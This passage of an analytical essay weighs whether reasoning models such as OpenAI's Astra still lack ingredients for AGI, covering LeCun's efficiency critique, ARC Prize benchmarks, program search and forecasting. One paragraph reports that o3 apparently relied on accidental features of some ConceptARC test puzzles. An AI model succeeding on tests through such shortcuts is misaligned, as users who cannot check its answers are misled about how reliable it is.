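Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks current systems still learn far too slowly. After an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, made with Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November 2026 that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) presents the proof as settled, but an announcement doesn't establish that, and LeCun's argument doesn't depend on it.

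Another user objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. A billion hours is 50 million times as long as 20 hours, but only about 10,000 times as long as the roughly 100,000 hours a 17-year-old has spent awake, which is still a very large gap. Another reply pointed out that driverless cars already carry passengers and called them better than human drivers, so LeCun's example also depends on requiring a car to work everywhere.

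LeCun's complaint and Astra's success at the games concern different kinds of efficiency. Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median person in an unfamiliar game, but it started with everything it had learned in training. Program search at the time of use would explain how a model can manage with few examples of a new task, but not how it could acquire the operations and guidance for that search from less data. Someone could therefore fully accept Chollet's account of o3 and still agree with LeCun.

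At the end of 2025, ARC Prize thought that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy on its first two benchmarks, but that the obstacle to human efficiency was a lack of ideas. Knoop had said "We are idea-constrained for AGI" in an ARC Prize statement on American AI policy earlier that year.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) provides some evidence that other methods could be cheaper. Its program, AlexNot, uses no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's grids. It solved 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle, at $0.000035 each. The neural system that won the 2025 competition scored 24%, and combining it with AlexNot gave 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard, so symbolic search found solutions that the network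 missed. Leading reasoning models solve about seven times as many of these puzzles as AlexNot does alone, but at a far higher price.

### What this does to forecasts based on computing power

A forecast that extrapolates from computing power alone assumes that developers already have every ingredient and only need more of it. Suppose such a forecast says that there will be enough computing power for AGI in four years. Let p be the probability that AGI also needs an idea nobody has had yet, and suppose that such ideas turn up at random after an average wait of eight years. The probability of AGI within five years is then

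(1 − p) + p(1 − e^(−5/8)).

This is 100% if p is zero, 73% if p is one half and 52% if p is 0.9. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the forecast of computing power is exactly right, but the example shows that the dispute about mechanism affects the result through p. People who think the last ingredient arrived with o1 and o3 should use a small p, and people who think reasoning models mainly retrieve should use a large one.

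However, the search account doesn't clearly support the optimistic forecast. If each extra step multiplies the computing power needed, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in the length of the programs a model can find. Nobody has measured how many steps the hardest human tasks require or how quickly guidance improves, and a forecaster would need to know both.

On the retrieval account, forecasters could still predict that machines will do most jobs, but they would have to extrapolate the number of fields for which companies can collect knowledge and build automatic checkers, rather than computing power. ARC Prize's review makes this point about reasoning models in general. It argues that because checkers and specialist knowledge are expensive, the pace of automation depends on how much talent, computing power and data society is willing to invest, and that many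 tasks a model could learn still cost too much.

Such forecasts have a poor record in both directions. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, yet their score on ARC-AGI-1 reached only about 10%. Extrapolating from model size would not have predicted the gain made by o3, which came from a new kind of training and more computation per answer. That supports people who expect progress to depend on new ideas. But in December 2025 ARC Prize thought that its games would require new ideas, and in March 2026 it still stated on the front page of its website that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence". Astra mastered the games in September 2026. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about Astra to show whether it contains a new idea, so outsiders can't tell whether ARC Prize was wrong or whether the idea came sooner than expected.

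*François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of 475 AI experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The first reasoning model was only six months old at the time, so it is unclear how many respondents counted reasoning models as a current approach. The survey also came long before Astra.

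### Whether the mechanism matters

Bubeck thinks the focus on mechanism is a distraction. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI builds models to solve important problems and speed up research, and that discussing what the models can do is more productive than objecting that they do it only for some particular reason.

Mitchell partly agrees. She compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, which works by statistical associations so complicated that nobody knows what they are. Scientists use it anyway, because they can test its predictions. Similarly, once nine mathematicians had checked the unit distance proof, it no longer mattered for geometry whether the model had searched for it, composed it or pieced it together from memory.

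She thinks the mechanism matters when people have to trust answers they can't check. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on problems with known answers. Users who can check its answers can throw away the other 5%. Users who can't check need to know whether the 95% still applies, and that depends on how the model gets its answers. Its accuracy will probably hold up if it follows a general procedure, but could fall to almost any level if it relies on accidental features of the test problems, as o3 seems to have done on some of the ConceptARC puzzles.

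People also trust doctors and engineers whose reasoning they can't inspect, because those experts have a good record. A model can build a record too, but a record is useful only for similar cases, and only if somebody finds out whether the advice was right. For a question such as whether a new policy will prevent a war, there may never be enough similar cases.

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. This requirement is more practical than Mitchell's because experimenters can test it by running the model many times on larger and stranger examples. But they still need to choose the examples, and a theory of the mechanism helps them guess where a model will fail.

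How chain-of-thought reasoning works also matters for Bubeck's aims. If the meaning of a chain of thought contributes little, there may be better ways to get right answers from a model than making it write like a person. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks researchers may be missing some of them.

### The "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to saying that nothing important was missing any more. At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, he predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, said "it might be about this model", and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this is a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, and not a claim that Astra had passed some test for AGI.

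ARC Prize published its results on the same day and drew a more limited conclusion. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It accepts that Astra can build a model of an unfamiliar game and pursue a goal without instructions, which is what ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure. But it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

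Marcus was pleased to see Astra building symbolic models, but he also denied that the score proved AGI. He proposed a different test: the ten tasks in a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. As far as Marcus knew, no AI system had done any of them by Astra's launch.

In July, before Astra, Kambhampati complained to Quanta Magazine about people who say a model has abilities because that might eventually become true. "That's not science. That is investment," he said. He would rather researchers admit they have no theory of how the models work than adopt a false one. His objection applies to the missing-ingredient argument even if Astra is as capable as OpenAI says, because the argument attributes that capability to recombination, and OpenAI's results alone don't show that recombination is the cause.

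Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This practical test doesn't depend on how the AI works. When Astra mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize was still working out what to test next. If LeCun is right about robots, ordinary kitchen chores are such tasks. Someone interested only in intellectual work might not count those, so even this test depends on how one defines AGI.

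### What else could be missing

#### Learning that lasts

When a reasoning model works out the rules of a game, the rules are recorded only in its chain of thought and any notes it keeps. Its weights stay the same, so in a new session without the notes it has to work out the rules again. A person who has learned the game usually still remembers how it works a week later.

Program search offers a natural solution, because a program is easy to save. Pang's system kept useful functions and built later programs from them, and Chollet wants a similar library shared across all of a system's tasks. Natural-language programs could go into such a library too, and the notes and files that Astra wrote during its games are a small step in that direction. But the library would have to be added to the search, because a chain of thought doesn't include one. It would also create a retrieval problem much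 like the one Kambhampati describes, since a model with 100,000 saved programs has to find the one it needs.

Reinforcement learning permanently changes a model's weights, but developers do it before release, and it requires many attempts and a way to check them. It doesn't let a model learn a customer's unusual accounting rules from a single afternoon's work.

#### Choosing goals

In March 2026, Knoop divided an agent's work into two halves, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). The first is to perceive a situation and carry out a known strategy. The second is to explore, build a model of the world, acquire goals and devise a strategy. He thought recent models had made progress mostly on the first.

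Part of the other half fits the program-search account well. A goal in one of ARC Prize's games amounts to a small program that takes a grid and returns "won" or "not won", for instance "won" when every connector touches another of the same colour. A player can propose such programs and test them against what happens, just as it tests theories of the controls. Astra had to do something equivalent, because nobody told it how to win.

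But each game has a goal that its designer chose and the player must find. A scientist has to decide which question to spend the next five years on, and no hidden rule determines the right choice. Program search begins once somebody has specified what counts as a solution, so it doesn't include choosing the question. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, which would come closer to testing that choice.

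#### Efficiency

Astra used fewer actions than most people, but it cost more. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or at most about $18 a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 on a set of at most 110 games, the number ARC Prize keeps private. That is at least $171 a game, nearly ten times as much. The difference in energy is far greater. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

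Prices for AI usually fall quickly, and amortized search gives one reason, since a better-trained model needs fewer attempts. So program search with learned guidance could close the gap in the cost of using a model. But it doesn't reduce the training needed to learn that guidance, and ARC Prize's definition of AGI concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills.

#### Judgement without a checker

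The program-search account includes judgement, because every program search needs an evaluator. But it doesn't explain where a good evaluator comes from when answers can't be checked automatically. For example, a model choosing among business strategies or interpretations of a historical event has to rely on its own judgement of each candidate.

More search can make the result worse if the model can't reliably check candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is badly wrong but looks better to the model than any sound one. If the model considers ten candidates, it has a 1% chance of finding and choosing such a candidate. If it considers 1,000, the chance is 63%. With a reliable checker, considering more candidates would do no harm.

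OpenAI's models must have had useful judgement to choose among unproved ideas in mathematics, but that judgement may come from training on problems whose final answers a computer could check. It is uncertain how far it carries over to subjects without such problems. To find out, researchers could train a model with checkable rewards in mathematics and code, keep a copy without that training, and have experts compare the two models' work in history or strategy without knowing which model wrote which. The experts should judge the early choices between approaches as well as the finished work, since a model could write more persuasively without choosing a better approach.
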